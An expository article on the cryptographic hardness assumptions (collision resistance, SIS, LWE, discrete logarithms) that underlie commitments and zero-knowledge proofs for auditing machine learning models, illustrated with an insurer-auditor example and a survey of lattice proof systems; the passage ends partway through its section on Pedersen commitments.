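# Cryptographic hardness assumptions for verifying machine learning models

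## Commitments, proofs and hardness assumptions

Cryptographic verification of a machine learning model lets the owner of a trained model prove facts about it to other people without showing them the model. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Later the owner uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove particular claims, for example that the model reaches a certain accuracy or that it produced a certain output. Cryptographers developed both tools in the 1980s for other purposes. The tools are secure only if certain computational problems are too hard for anyone to solve in practice, and nobody has proved that they are.

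### The insurer, the auditor and the customer

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe a case that shows who needs what. An insurance company uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know how accurate the model is, but the company treats it as a trade secret. After the audit, a customer whose claim the company has denied wants to know that the audited model made the decision, and not a harsher one that the company has since put in its place. The usual arrangement runs as follows:

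1. The insurer publishes a commitment to the weights of its model.
2. The auditor supplies past claims whose correct outcomes are known, and the insurer proves that the committed model decides enough of them correctly. The auditor can then sign the commitment.
3. With each new decision, the insurer sends the customer a proof that the committed model produced that decision from the customer's data.

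A model, for this purpose, is a function h with weights inside it. It takes the data x of a claim and returns 1 for "approve" or 0 for "deny". A property is a yes-or-no predicate f on the model and perhaps some data. To express accuracy, take a set S of n past claims xᵢ with correct outcomes yᵢ, and count the mistakes:

error(h, S) = (number of i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

The predicate f(h, S) equals 1 if this error is at most a public threshold t, say 5%, and 0 otherwise. Other predicates can compare the approval rates of two groups of customers, or test whether h is the exact result of running a stated training procedure on stated data.

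### What a commitment guarantees

A commitment scheme is an algorithm that takes a message m, here the file of weights, and a random string ρ, and returns a string com = Commit(m; ρ). To open the commitment, the insurer would reveal m and ρ, and anybody could rerun the algorithm and check that the result matches com. The simplest scheme appends ρ to the weights and applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a fixed number of bits, often 256. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, compares a commitment to a locked box that the sender hands over while keeping the key. The insurer never opens the commitment publicly and only proves statements about the weights.

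Binding means that no efficient algorithm can find one string com and two different messages that both open it, except with negligible probability. ("Efficient" and "negligible" are defined precisely below.) Binding rules out model switching, in which the insurer passes the audit with a careful model, decides real claims with another, and says that both match the published commitment.

Hiding protects the insurer. It is defined by a game in which an attacker names two models, receives a commitment to one of them chosen by a coin flip, and guesses which model was chosen. The scheme is hiding if no efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability noticeably above one half. Hiding stops a competitor from reading the weights off the published string and from confirming a guess about the model. If the insurer had hashed its weights without the random string ρ, a competitor who suspected that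 it was using some freely available model could hash that model and see whether the strings matched.

### What a proof guarantees

Before the audit, the insurer (the prover) and the auditor (the verifier) agree on a relation, which is a test with a public input (the statement) and a private input (the witness). The statement is com and S, and the witness is h and ρ. The test succeeds if com = Commit(h; ρ) and f(h, S) = 1. At the end of the audit, the verifier accepts or rejects. Proof systems for auditing normally need three properties.

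Completeness means that a prover who holds a valid witness and follows the protocol convinces an honest verifier. An auditor therefore cannot fail such a prover's model when it meets the threshold and blame the protocol. Completeness also excludes a protocol that rejects everyone, which would never accept a false claim but would be useless.

Knowledge soundness protects the auditor against a dishonest insurer by guaranteeing that a prover whose proof the verifier accepts actually holds a valid witness. Plain soundness guarantees only that such a witness exists, which is almost no assurance for a hash-based commitment. As Thaler points out, cryptographic hash functions typically reach every possible output, so some file hashes to any given value. If a model with a million 32-bit weights decides claims well, changing the last bit of any selection of weights gives 2^1,000,000 models that behave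 almost identically, but there are only 2^256 possible commitments. Practically every commitment therefore matches some accurate model, even one that the insurer made to a bad model, so the auditor needs to know that the insurer actually has the accurate model.

Cryptographers make "has in hand" precise with an extractor, an efficient algorithm that has access to the prover's program and outputs a witness. It can typically rewind the program and rerun it with different challenges. In the definition that Luck and colleagues use, the probability that the extractor finds a valid witness is at least the probability that the verifier accepts, minus a small number κ called the knowledge error. If a cheating insurer could pass the audit half the time, the extractor would extract a qualifying model from the insurer's program almost half the time. This does not conflict with keeping the model secret,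 because the extractor exists only in the security argument. A real auditor sees a single run and cannot rewind the insurer's computers.

The zero-knowledge property prevents a proof from revealing the model's weights. A proof has this property if an efficient algorithm called a simulator, which knows the statement but has never seen the weights, can produce a fake record of the conversation that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. The auditor can therefore compute nothing from the real record that they could not have computed without it. This prevents the auditor, or someone who obtains the auditor's files, from reconstructing the model from the proof. The weakest version of the definition covers only verifiers who follow the protocol and study the record afterwards, so an audit that expects verifiers to break the protocol needs a stronger version. Zero knowledge also covers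 only the proof. A customer still sees the model's decision, and someone who collects many decisions learns something about the model from them.

A short proof need not be zero-knowledge, and one that isn't could leak information about the insurer's weights. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short and quick to check.

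### Hardness assumptions and reductions

The security parameter λ is a number the designer chooses, and it sets the size of the keys, hashes and other objects in the scheme. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. It may use random numbers. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/λ^c once λ is large enough. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not.

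A hardness assumption is the claim that no efficient algorithm solves random instances of a stated problem with more than negligible probability. The best-known example is factoring, where the problem is to find two random n-bit primes p and q given their product N = pq. The assumption must specify how instances are drawn, because half of all whole numbers are even and finding a factor of those is trivial. Another example is the short integer solution problem, which asks for a small nonzero solution to random linear equations.

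The asymptotic definition is too loose for a deployed system because it does not establish the security of any particular key size, so practitioners give a security level in bits. A scheme has λ bits of security if the best attack takes about 2^λ operations, and 128 is a common target. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would need roughly ten trillion years to perform 2^128. The security level is usually smaller than the size of the object in bits. For example, a 256-bit hash gives 128 bits of security against collisions. Hashing random files will produce two with the same hash after about 2^128 attempts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files. Thaler adds that quantum algorithms could in principle find collisions in a k-bit hash in about 2^(k/3) steps, so the same security level would require a 384-bit hash.

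A reduction connects a scheme to an assumption. It is a proof that any efficient method of breaking the scheme can serve as an efficient method of solving the underlying problem. For the hash commitment com = H(m, ρ), where ρ has a fixed length, it takes four lines:

1. Suppose an efficient algorithm B breaks binding with probability ε, so that it outputs (m, ρ) and (m′, ρ′) with m ≠ m′ and H(m, ρ) = H(m′, ρ′).
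2. Build an algorithm C that runs B and outputs those two inputs.
3. The inputs differ and have the same hash, so C finds a collision in H with probability ε, in practically the same time.
4. If no efficient algorithm finds collisions with more than negligible probability, then ε is negligible and the commitment is binding.

(Strictly, the assumption concerns a hash function drawn at random from a large family. For one fixed function, a program with a collision already written into it always exists, even if nobody knows how to write it.)

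A similar argument links the audit to the customer's decision. If the insurer can pass the audit, an extractor can obtain a model that opens com and meets the threshold. If the insurer can also convince the customer, an extractor can obtain a model that opens com and produces the decision. If these models differed, the extractors would have found two openings of one commitment, which binding forbids. The model that produces the customer's decision is therefore the same one that meets the threshold.

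A reduction proves that a scheme is secure if a certain problem is hard, but the hardness of that problem remains an assumption. With reductions, a whole family of schemes can rely on one problem that many people have tried to solve. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, argue for relying on assumptions that are independent of the constructions built on them. One could instead assume directly that a particular commitment scheme is binding, but few researchers other than its designers would have a reason to test that assumption. Researchers cannot yet eliminate assumptions altogether, because a proof that collisions are hard to find, in the sense used here, would also prove that P differs from NP, the central open question of complexity theory.

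### Guarantees against unlimited computing power

Some guarantees need no hardness assumption. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the comparison misses the error with probability at most 1/p, no matter how much computing power went into choosing C. This kind of guarantee is called statistical, while a computational guarantee holds only against an adversary with limited computing power. In *ZK Proofs*, Katz uses the same distinction to separate proof systems from arguments. In a proof system, a false statement passes with probability at most 2^−λ against every prover, and in an argument this has to hold only against efficient provers. Most of what the industry calls zero-knowledge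 proofs are arguments in this sense.

A commitment cannot be both statistically binding and statistically hiding. If com reveals nothing about the model even to someone with unlimited computing power, then it must be compatible with other models too, and an insurer with unlimited computing power could open it as one of them. If com is compatible with only one model, an outsider with unlimited computing power could find that model by trying them all.

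The choice matters in practice because binding and hiding have to last for different periods. Binding has to hold while people rely on the commitment. If the insurer retires the model in 2030 and someone learns to break binding in 2040, the audit was still sound when the auditor accepted it. Hiding has to hold as long as the weights are worth protecting, because a competitor can store the commitment and proofs today and attack them later.

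A succinct proof about a large committed model is normally an argument, because the commitment is too short to determine the weights. A model with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings but only 2^256 possible commitments, so an average commitment matches 2^31,999,744 models. The insurer is bound to the first only because a second is hard to find. The insurer could instead encrypt every weight and publish the result, which determines the model uniquely, but that string is at least as long as the model, and its secrecy would rest on a computational assumption.

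The other reason concerns the proof. Thaler reports strong evidence that succinct proofs with statistical soundness do not exist for general computations, where "succinct" means that total communication grows more slowly than the length of the witness (here, the weights). If such proofs existed with communication logarithmic in the witness length, there would be short interactive proofs that a logical circuit has no satisfying input, which complexity theorists widely believe is impossible. If the communication only had to be shorter than the witness, the known consequences would be weaker but still surprising. Because this evidence concerns general statements, a special property of a particular model might still have a short, statistically sound proof.

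Giving up statistical soundness allows proofs to be much smaller than the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the resources that proving requires, lists a system that proves one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens with a proof of under 200 kilobytes. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 26 gigabytes, about 130,000 times as much.

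### Three questions about an accepted proof

An auditor who has accepted a proof may still be wrong about the model, and the mistake can lie in three places.

The theorems apply to the verification algorithm as its designers specified it, but the program on the auditor's computer may contain a bug or check the proof against a different commitment from the one the auditor signed. The translation of the model into equations can also be wrong. As Xia and colleagues put it, a valid proof certifies the encoded relation. If a programmer leaves out one equation, an insurer may therefore be able to prove an accuracy that its model does not have. Reviewing and testing the software can catch these errors, but basing the proof on a harder computational problem would not.

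If the underlying problem were not hard, the failure would be difficult to notice. An insurer that could find collisions at will could open its commitment to whichever model suited it, and every check would succeed. The proof does not show whether the problem is hard, so the auditor has to rely on what researchers know about it. With trusted hardware, the main alternative, a protected processor attests that it ran the right program, and the auditor has to trust its manufacturer and whoever guards the machine instead.

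The proved statement may not capture what the auditor cares about. The predicate above concerns only the claims in S, and Luck and colleagues show that a model can do well on those and badly on other claims of the same kind. They stress that such failures involve no technical break of the cryptography. The customer's proof is similarly limited, because it links a decision only to the committed model and a particular input. If a clerk typed the wrong repair cost into the claim, the proof will still be valid for the decision based on that cost.

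## The short integer solution problem and lattice commitments

A hash commitment fixes a model's weights, but it is awkward to use in proofs about them. For example, the hashes of two vectors can't be combined into a commitment to the vectors' sum. In a lattice commitment, the owner multiplies a vector of small integers by a public random matrix, so adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the vectors. The scheme is binding if the short integer solution problem (SIS), introduced in a 1996 paper by Miklós Ajtai, is hard.

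### Short solutions to linear equations

An instance of SIS has m equations, n unknowns, a modulus q and a length bound β. The matrix A has m rows and n columns, and each entry is a uniformly random whole number from 0 to q − 1. The task is to find a vector x of n integers such that

Ax = 0 (mod q) and 0 < ‖x‖ ≤ β,

where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²) is the length of x. The SIS assumption is that no efficient algorithm succeeds with more than negligible probability, for parameters that grow suitably with the security parameter.

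Take q = 17 and a single equation, with A = (3, 5, 11, 14):

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 11x₃ + 14x₄ = 0 (mod 17)

Without the length bound, the problem can be solved with school algebra. Setting x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = 0 leaves 3x₁ = −5 (mod 17), so x₁ = 4. For m equations in n unknowns, the solver can use Gaussian elimination, choosing n − m unknowns freely and calculating the other m. But this method doesn't keep the calculated values small. If q is about four billion, they are typically about a billion away from zero.

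The vector (1, 0, 0, 1) is a much shorter solution, because 3 + 14 = 17. Anyone can find it by trying all 16 vectors of zeros and ones, but with a thousand unknowns there would be 2^1000 vectors to try.

The parameters must be chosen carefully. If β is at least q, then (q, 0, …, 0) is a valid solution and the problem is trivial. If β is very small, there may be no solution. Extra columns never make the problem harder, because an attacker can set the corresponding unknowns to zero. Extra rows add equations that x must satisfy.

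The solutions of Ax = 0 (mod q) form a regular grid in n-dimensional space, called a lattice, because adding or subtracting two solutions gives another solution. A basis is a set of vectors whose whole-number combinations reach every point of the grid. Elimination easily produces a basis, but its vectors are generally long, and solving SIS requires finding a short vector in the lattice. The main theoretical reason to expect this to be difficult is Ajtai's theorem, which connects random instances of SIS to the hardest instances of certain lattice problems.

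### Ajtai's hash and the binding proof

Ajtai's hash function multiplies a vector of zeros and ones by A and reduces the result modulo q. Suppose a model has four weights, each 0 or 1. With the matrix above, the weights (0, 1, 1, 0) give 5 + 11 = 16. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) give 33, which is also 16 modulo 17. The two models have the same commitment, and the difference between them is (1, 0, 0, 1), the short solution found earlier.

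This collision was avoidable, because four weights give only 16 possible vectors and there are 17 possible values. With A = (1, 2, 4, 8), for instance, the sums run from 0 to 15 and never repeat. A fifth weight gives 32 vectors for the same 17 values, so at least two vectors must collide whatever the matrix.

Collisions must exist once 2^n exceeds q^m, which is always the case when the commitment is shorter than the data. As with a hash commitment, security depends on nobody finding a collision. If m is 1,024 and q is about 2^32, for example, a commitment takes up 4 kilobytes regardless of the model's size.

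To commit to weights that are small but not just 0 or 1, the owner publishes t = As (mod q), where s is a vector of length at most β. The proof that this is binding is short:

1. Suppose an efficient algorithm B receives A and, with probability ε, outputs two different vectors s and s′, each of length at most β, such that As = As′ = t (mod q).
2. Build an algorithm C that runs B and outputs x = s − s′.
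3. Subtracting the two equations gives Ax = 0 (mod q).
4. The vector x is not zero, because s and s′ differ.
5. Its length is at most 2β, because the difference of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together.
6. C therefore solves SIS with bound 2β with probability ε. If that problem is hard, ε is negligible.

The designer must choose parameters for which SIS is hard at 2β, not just at β. Drawing the random matrix A also selects a hash function from a large family. zkSecurity, a firm that reviews cryptographic systems, points out that everyone can generate A from a short public seed, so the scheme needs no trusted party to set it up.

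The additive property follows from the rules of matrix multiplication. If t commits to s and t′ commits to s′, then ct + c′t′ commits to cs + c′s′ for any whole numbers c and c′. The combined vector is usually longer than either part, so c and c′ must be small and the number of combinations must be limited.

### Encoding a model's weights

Developers usually train networks with floating-point weights, which do not fit this scheme directly. They already use quantisation to make models smaller and faster, and it replaces each weight with a small whole number times a shared scale factor. The owner can commit to the whole numbers and either publish the scale factors or commit to them separately. Any proof then applies to the quantised model, not to the floating-point original whose accuracy an insurer may have measured.

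Even whole numbers may be larger than the designer would like, in which case the owner can commit to their digits instead. In binary, with the lowest digit first, 11 becomes (1, 1, 0, 1), because 11 = 1 + 2 + 8. Suppose a model has a million 8-bit weights, shifted to run from 0 to 255. If the owner commits to the weights directly, the difference between two models can have length up to 255,000. If the owner commits to their binary digits, the vector has eight million entries, but the difference has length at most about 2,800. A smaller bound makes SIS harder and so allows fewer rows or a smaller modulus, but the matrix needs eight times as many columns.

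In *Polynomial Commitments from Lattices*, Cini, Malavolta and colleagues define an opening of such a commitment as any short vector s that satisfies As = t and recombines to the committed numbers. The vector need not contain the exact binary digits, because requiring them would break the additive property. For example, the digits of 3 are (1, 1, 0) and those of 1 are (1, 0, 0). Their sum, (2, 1, 0), recombines to 4, although the binary digits of 4 are (0, 0, 1).

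### Proving that the committed vector is short

Step 5 of the binding proof used the length of both vectors. If a verifier accepted openings of any length, the commitment would barely bind the prover. In the small example, an insurer that has committed to (0, 1, 1, 0) could later claim that the weights were (12, 0, 0, 1), since 36 + 14 = 50, which is also 16 modulo 17. With 1,024 equations and a million weights, the insurer could normally choose 998,976 weights freely and calculate the remaining 1,024 by elimination. The calculated weights would be huge, and the verifier could detect the fraud only by checking their size.

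The verifier cannot see the weights, so the proof has to cover this check. zkSecurity's *Playing with LaBRADOR* explains how to do this with random projections. The verifier sends a random matrix with 256 rows, whose entries are 0 with probability one half and 1 or −1 with probability one quarter each. The prover multiplies the committed vector by this matrix and returns the 256 results. On average, the squared length of the reply is 128 times that of the committed vector, and with very high probability the reply is between √30 and √337 times as long as the vector. The verifier accepts the reply if its length is at most √128 · β.

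Because the test is approximate, a vector about 2.07 times the length limit (the square root of 128/30) could still pass, so the parameters must make SIS hard for these longer vectors too. An honest prover whose vector is close to the limit fails about half the time and asks for a new matrix. The 256 results are linear functions of the weights, so sending them openly reveals something about the model.

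### Learning with errors and hiding

Ajtai's commitment is not hiding in the form described so far, because it involves no randomness. As arnaucube notes in *Notes on Labrador, a lattice-based SNARK scheme*, appending a small random vector to the message can make the commitment hiding. It becomes

t = A₁s + A₂r (mod q),

where s holds the weights, r holds fresh small random numbers, and A₁ and A₂ are two parts of the public matrix. The binding proof works as before, with s and r together as the short vector.

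If r contains somewhat more than m log₂ q bits of randomness, then A₂r is almost uniformly distributed, so it masks A₁s even from someone with unlimited computing power. For the 4-kilobyte commitment above, r must contain more than 32,768 random bits. A shorter r can be enough if the designer also assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard.

LWE is the problem of recovering a secret vector k from random linear equations whose right-hand sides carry small errors. With the same matrix A, it has m secret numbers and n equations:

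b = Aᵀk + e (mod q)

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, and e is a vector of small errors. The attacker knows A and b. Suppose again that q = 17 and A = (3, 5, 11, 14), and that the secret is 6. The exact right-hand sides are 1, 13, 15 and 16, and dividing the first by 3 modulo 17 gives the secret. Now add the errors 1, 0, −1 and 1, which makes b = (2, 13, 14, 0). Solving the four equations separately gives 12, 6, 9 and 0 for the secret. Trying all 17 possible secrets still works, because only 6 leaves errors of at most 1 in every equation. With hundreds of secret numbers that search is infeasible, and elimination fails because each step multiplies and adds the errors until they hide the secret.

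Hiding relies on a version of LWE in which the attacker only has to distinguish b from a uniformly random vector. The designer sets up A₂ and r so that A₂r has the form of b, with both the secret and the errors taken from r. If the attacker can't distinguish A₂r from a uniformly random vector, adding it to A₁s hides the weights.

At the sizes used for commitments, SIS has a vast number of solutions and finding any of them counts as success, which is why it suits binding. An LWE instance instead contains one planted secret. A short SIS solution x also helps break LWE. Multiplying b by x cancels the secret, since Ax = 0, and leaves only a combination of the errors. In the example, x = (1, 0, 0, 1) picks out the first and last entries of b, which add up to 2, the sum of their errors. For a random b, the two entries could have added up to anything from 0 to 16. An efficient method for finding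 sufficiently short SIS solutions would therefore break LWE, so LWE is the stronger assumption.

### Rings and modules

Unstructured matrices are too large to be practical. With 1,024 rows, a million columns and 32-bit entries, A takes up about 4 gigabytes. Generating A from a seed avoids storing it, but not the work of computing the entries and multiplying by them.

Cryptographers therefore replace the individual numbers in A with polynomials. In LaBRADOR, a proof system that Beullens and Seiler published in 2023, these polynomials have 64 coefficients modulo q, and X^64 counts as −1. To see why this saves space, take polynomials with just two coefficients, where X² = −1:

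(a₀ + a₁X)(x₀ + x₁X) = (a₀x₀ − a₁x₁) + (a₁x₀ + a₀x₁)X

In terms of coefficients, this multiplies (x₀, x₁) by a matrix with rows (a₀, −a₁) and (a₁, a₀), so two random numbers determine all four entries. With 64 coefficients, 64 random numbers determine 4,096 entries, and the 4-gigabyte matrix shrinks to 64 megabytes. Multiplication is also faster because there are fast algorithms for multiplying polynomials.

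The ring version of SIS has a single row of polynomials, and the module version, Module-SIS, allows several. Nguyen and Seiler's *Greyhound* states Module-SIS in the same way as SIS: given a random matrix of polynomials, find a nonzero vector of polynomials with small coefficients that the matrix sends to zero. Each step of the binding proof carries over. Module-SIS is still a separate assumption, since an algorithm might exploit the repeated entries and fail on unstructured matrices. Because of this structure, multiplying a short solution by X gives another solution of the same length.

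Polynomials also help with proofs, in which a verifier often challenges the prover with random multipliers. These have to be small so that committed vectors stay short. Few whole numbers are small enough, so a cheating prover could guess which one the verifier will pick. But there are more than 2^100 polynomials with 64 coefficients that are each −1, 0 or 1.

### LaBRADOR and Greyhound

LaBRADOR proves that the prover knows short vectors that satisfy a list of equations made of dot products. The prover commits to the vectors, the verifier replies with random small multipliers c₁, …, cᵣ, and the prover combines the vectors s₁, …, sᵣ into one:

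z = c₁s₁ + … + cᵣsᵣ

Because the commitments are additive, the verifier can check z against the same combination of them. The remaining checks are themselves dot-product equations about z and a few other short vectors. Instead of sending these vectors, the prover can run the protocol again to prove that they satisfy the equations. According to zkSecurity, this recursion runs six or seven times in practice. Proofs are about 50 kilobytes, but the verifier's work grows in proportion to the size of the statement.

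Greyhound, from 2024, uses LaBRADOR to build a polynomial commitment. This is a commitment to a polynomial f that lets the prover later prove its value at a chosen point. A model's weights can serve as the coefficients. Suppose f has 16 coefficients, f₀ to f₁₅. Put them into a 4-by-4 table F, with f₀ to f₃ in the first column, f₄ to f₇ in the second, and so on. Then

f(x) = (1, x, x², x³) · F · (1, x⁴, x⁸, x¹²)ᵀ

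In general a polynomial with N coefficients fills a table with about √N rows and √N columns. The basic protocol works as follows:

1. The prover writes each column in small digits, giving short vectors sᵢ, and computes a commitment tᵢ = Asᵢ for each column. The prover then writes all the tᵢ in digits and commits to those with a second matrix B. The result, u, is the published commitment, and its size does not grow with the number of columns.
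2. To prove that f(x) = y, the prover sends w, the product of (1, x, x², x³) and F. The verifier multiplies w by (1, x⁴, x⁸, x¹²)ᵀ and checks that the result is y.
3. The verifier sends random small multipliers cᵢ. The prover returns the digits of the tᵢ and the combined vector z = Σcᵢsᵢ.
4. The verifier checks that z and the digits are short, that the digits give u, and that Az = Σcᵢtᵢ. The verifier also evaluates the column that z encodes at x and checks that the result equals Σcᵢwᵢ.

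A prover who sent a wrong w would pass the checks only if the random multipliers happened to cancel the error. Everything the prover sends is about √N in size, which is still large for a large model. Greyhound therefore replaces w with a short commitment and uses LaBRADOR to prove that the prover knows vectors that would pass all the checks. That proof covers about √N numbers rather than N, so the verifier's work is also about √N.

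Nguyen and Seiler report evaluation proofs of 53 kilobytes for polynomials of degree up to 2^30, which can hold about a billion weights. On one core of an Intel server processor, committing to such a polynomial took 132 seconds, proving an evaluation took 41 seconds and verifying the proof took 2.8 seconds. The proof is only slightly larger than the 46 kilobytes they report for degree 2^26. An earlier scheme by Cini and colleagues, which also relies on Module-SIS and needs no trusted setup, has proofs of 5.17 megabytes at degree 2^30.

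The opening extracted in Greyhound's security proof may not be short. To recover sᵢ, the extractor obtains two answers z and z′ to challenges that differ only in the i-th multiplier, which is c in one and c′ in the other. Subtracting gives (c − c′)sᵢ = z − z′. The right-hand side is short, but sᵢ may not be, because recovering it requires dividing by c − c′. Nguyen and Seiler therefore accept a weaker opening, which consists of a vector s and a small invertible multiplier d for which ds is short.

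This still binds the prover. Suppose one column's commitment has two different such openings, s with multiplier c and s′ with multiplier c′. Then cc′(s − s′) is short, because it equals c′ times the short vector cs minus c times the short vector c′s′. It is nonzero because c and c′ are invertible, and A maps it to zero, so it solves Module-SIS, though with a larger length bound than in the simple binding proof.

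### Faster verification and the vanishing SIS assumption

*Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) reduces the verifier's work without changing the assumption. It handles multilinear polynomials, in which no variable is raised to a power above one, so a polynomial in ℓ variables has 2^ℓ coefficients. It combines Greyhound with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one value of a polynomial. The verifier no longer has to multiply 64-coefficient polynomials. Nguyen and colleagues report verification 12.5 times as fast as Greyhound's, with proofs of about 55 kilobytes. The verifier's work still grows with roughly the square root of the polynomial's size.

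Random matrices are one obstacle to doing better. Nguyen, in *Towards Fast Verification*, observes that the verifier in an earlier family of lattice proofs has to process the whole of A, and raises the possibility of giving A more structure. The vanishing SIS assumption uses a matrix filled with powers of random values. With q = 17 and the random value 3, for example, the powers 1, 3, 9 and 27 reduce modulo 17 to the matrix (1, 3, 9, 10), and (1, 0, 1, −1) is a short solution because 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. Equivalently, the polynomial 1 + X² − X³ has small coefficients and vanishes at 3 modulo 17. The assumption is that nobody can find such polynomials at realistic sizes. Because one random value determines a whole row, the verifier can compute some sums over the row with a formula, as for a geometric series, without going through its entries.

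Kallesoe and Khoshakhlagh (2026), in *Grand Danois*, switch to vanishing SIS for this reason. Their verifier's work grows only with the number of variables ℓ and the security parameter, so doubling the number of coefficients adds one step of work. They estimate proofs of 80 to 90 kilobytes for polynomials of size 2^32. This requires a stronger assumption than Module-SIS, however, because an attacker may be able to exploit the fact that the entries are powers.

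There is some reason for caution about new lattice assumptions. Several earlier polynomial commitments relied on a newly proposed assumption about what a successful prover must know, and Nguyen and Seiler report that other researchers have since broken it with both classical and quantum methods. Vanishing SIS is a different assumption, but a company that needs a commitment to last for years may still find Hachi's slower verification worth accepting.

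### Lattice commitments and neural networks

None of the lattice systems described here has been reported to prove neural network inference, although less prominent work may exist. Greyhound, Hachi and Grand Danois prove the values of polynomials. Proving inference also requires a protocol that turns the network's computation into claims about such values.

The closest working system is Lattice Jolt, which proves that an ordinary computer program ran correctly. It uses Akita, a successor to Hachi that also relies on Module-SIS and that its developer, LayerZero (2026), describes as ready for production. In *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, a16z crypto, the investment firm behind Jolt, reports proofs of under 100 kilobytes and a speed of more than two million processor cycles per second on a laptop, or ten million with the laptop's graphics processor. These are the firm's own figures, and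 none is for a neural network. A developer could in principle write a network's inference as a program for Jolt, and at the higher speed a run of ten billion cycles would take about 17 minutes to prove. Quantised networks should suit the commitment, since a16z crypto notes that committing takes little computation when most entries are zero or small.

Secrecy is a further obstacle. The security theorem for Greyhound covers completeness, binding and knowledge soundness but not hiding, and Cini and colleagues explicitly leave hiding out because they focus on short proofs. The announcement of Lattice Jolt leaves zero knowledge to a companion paper. Lattice proofs can be zero-knowledge, however. In *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Applications*, Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon prove knowledge of a short vector s with As = t under Module-SIS and Module-LWE, the polynomial version of LWE.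 Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) build on Greyhound in *Jindo* and add hiding for evaluations. An insurer that wants to keep its weights secret would need such protection throughout the proof.

The same difficulty affects lattice folding schemes such as LatticeFold and SuperNeo. Folding combines many instances of a statement, such as the repeated steps of a long computation, into one, so that the prover needs only one final proof. It relies on the commitments being additive, and the prover must split vectors into digits to stop them from growing. Dall'Ava (2026) points out in *LatticeBlindFold* that the messages in nearly all existing folding schemes leak information about the data being folded, which for a private model could include its weights.

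LatticeBlindFold is a version of SuperNeo that avoids the leak for a single interactive step. The prover masks the messages and discards some of its random choices, so that the ones it keeps do not depend on the secret data. To do this, it must split numbers into 26 or 31 digits, depending on the variant. The number of digits grows with the size of the problem, while SuperNeo's is fixed. Dall'Ava developed the scheme with a view to Jolt Atlas, a framework for proofs about machine learning. LatticeBlindFold is a feasibility result that folds one new instance and leaves the final proof to later work.

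## Discrete logarithms, pairings and hash functions

Most provers for neural networks use commitment schemes that are older than the lattice-based ones. According to Xia and colleagues, most systems for large models commit to the weights with elliptic curves, while others use hash functions. The elliptic-curve schemes rely on the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem or on a stronger related assumption, and the hash-based schemes rely on collision resistance.

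### Discrete logarithms and Pedersen commitments

In a group with a prime number p of elements, every element is a power of a generator g. Anyone can compute g^a quickly from g and a. The discrete logarithm problem is to find a, given g and g^a for a random a.

As a small example, the 11 distinct powers of 2 modulo 23 are, in order, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1. The discrete logarithm of 3 to base 2 is 8, because 3 is eighth in the list. Real schemes use points on an elliptic curve, typically about 2^256 of them, which is too many to search one by one.

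A Pedersen vector commitment to the weights w₁, …, wₙ is a single group element:

C = g₁^w₁ · g₂^w₂ · … · gₙ^wₙ · h^r

The weights are integers modulo p, and r is a fresh random number. The generators g₁, …, gₙ and h are public, but designers must choose them so that nobody knows the discrete logarithm of one relative to another. They can do this without a trusted party by hashing public strings to points on the curve.

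A second opening of the same commitment can reveal a discrete logarithm. Suppose the small group has generators 2 and 3, and h^r is left out. The weights (1, 2) give 2 · 3² = 18, and the weights (6, 0) give 2⁶ = 64, which is also 18 modulo 23. Anyone who holds both openings therefore knows that 2 · 3² = 2⁶, and dividing by 2 gives 3² = 2⁵. Exponents in this group are counted modulo 11, and 2 · 8 = 16 is 5 modulo 11, so the discrete logarithm of 3 to base 2 is 8.

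The general proof of binding works in the same way:

1. Suppose an efficient algorithm B finds two different openings of one commitment with probability ε.
2. Dividing one opening by the other gives g₁^d₁ · … · gₙ^dₙ · h^d₀ = 1, where the exponents are the differences between the openings and are not all zero.
3. Build an algorithm D that receives g and y = g^a and has to find a. D makes each generator itself as g^s · y^t, with fresh random s and t, and runs B on the result.
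4. The relation between the generators becomes S + aT = 0 (mod p), where S is the sum of each difference times its s, and T is the sum of each difference times its t.
5. The generators reveal nothing about the values of t, so T is zero with probability only 1/p. Otherwise D computes a = −S/T.

D therefore finds discrete logarithms with probability almost ε, and if that problem is hard, ε is negligible.

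Hiding needs no assumption, because for any other list of weights, exactly one value of r would have given the same C. Even someone with unlimited computing power therefore learns nothing about the weights from C. Since C can be opened to other weights, binding does depend on an assumption. An insurer that could compute discrete logarithms could find another opening and switch models after the audit.

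Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg note in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (2010) that the simpler commitment g^m is unconditionally binding, while its hiding relies on the hardness of discrete logarithms. The hiding also assumes that m is random. If m is an 8-bit weight, a competitor can find it by trying all 256 possible values.

### Proving values of a Pedersen-committed polynomial

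Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their vectors. The vectors' entries can be any size, unlike those in a lattice commitment, so binding doesn't require a proof that the weights are small.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing trained language models, uses the additive property to prove values of a polynomial whose coefficients are the model's weights. As in Greyhound, the prover arranges the weights in a matrix, here with one blinded commitment per row. The verifier raises the row commitments to suitable powers and multiplies the results to get a commitment to a combination of the rows. The prover then only has to prove a dot product between that combined row and a public vector. A square matrix of 2^30 weights has 32,768 row commitments, which take up about 1.5 megabytes at 48 bytes each.

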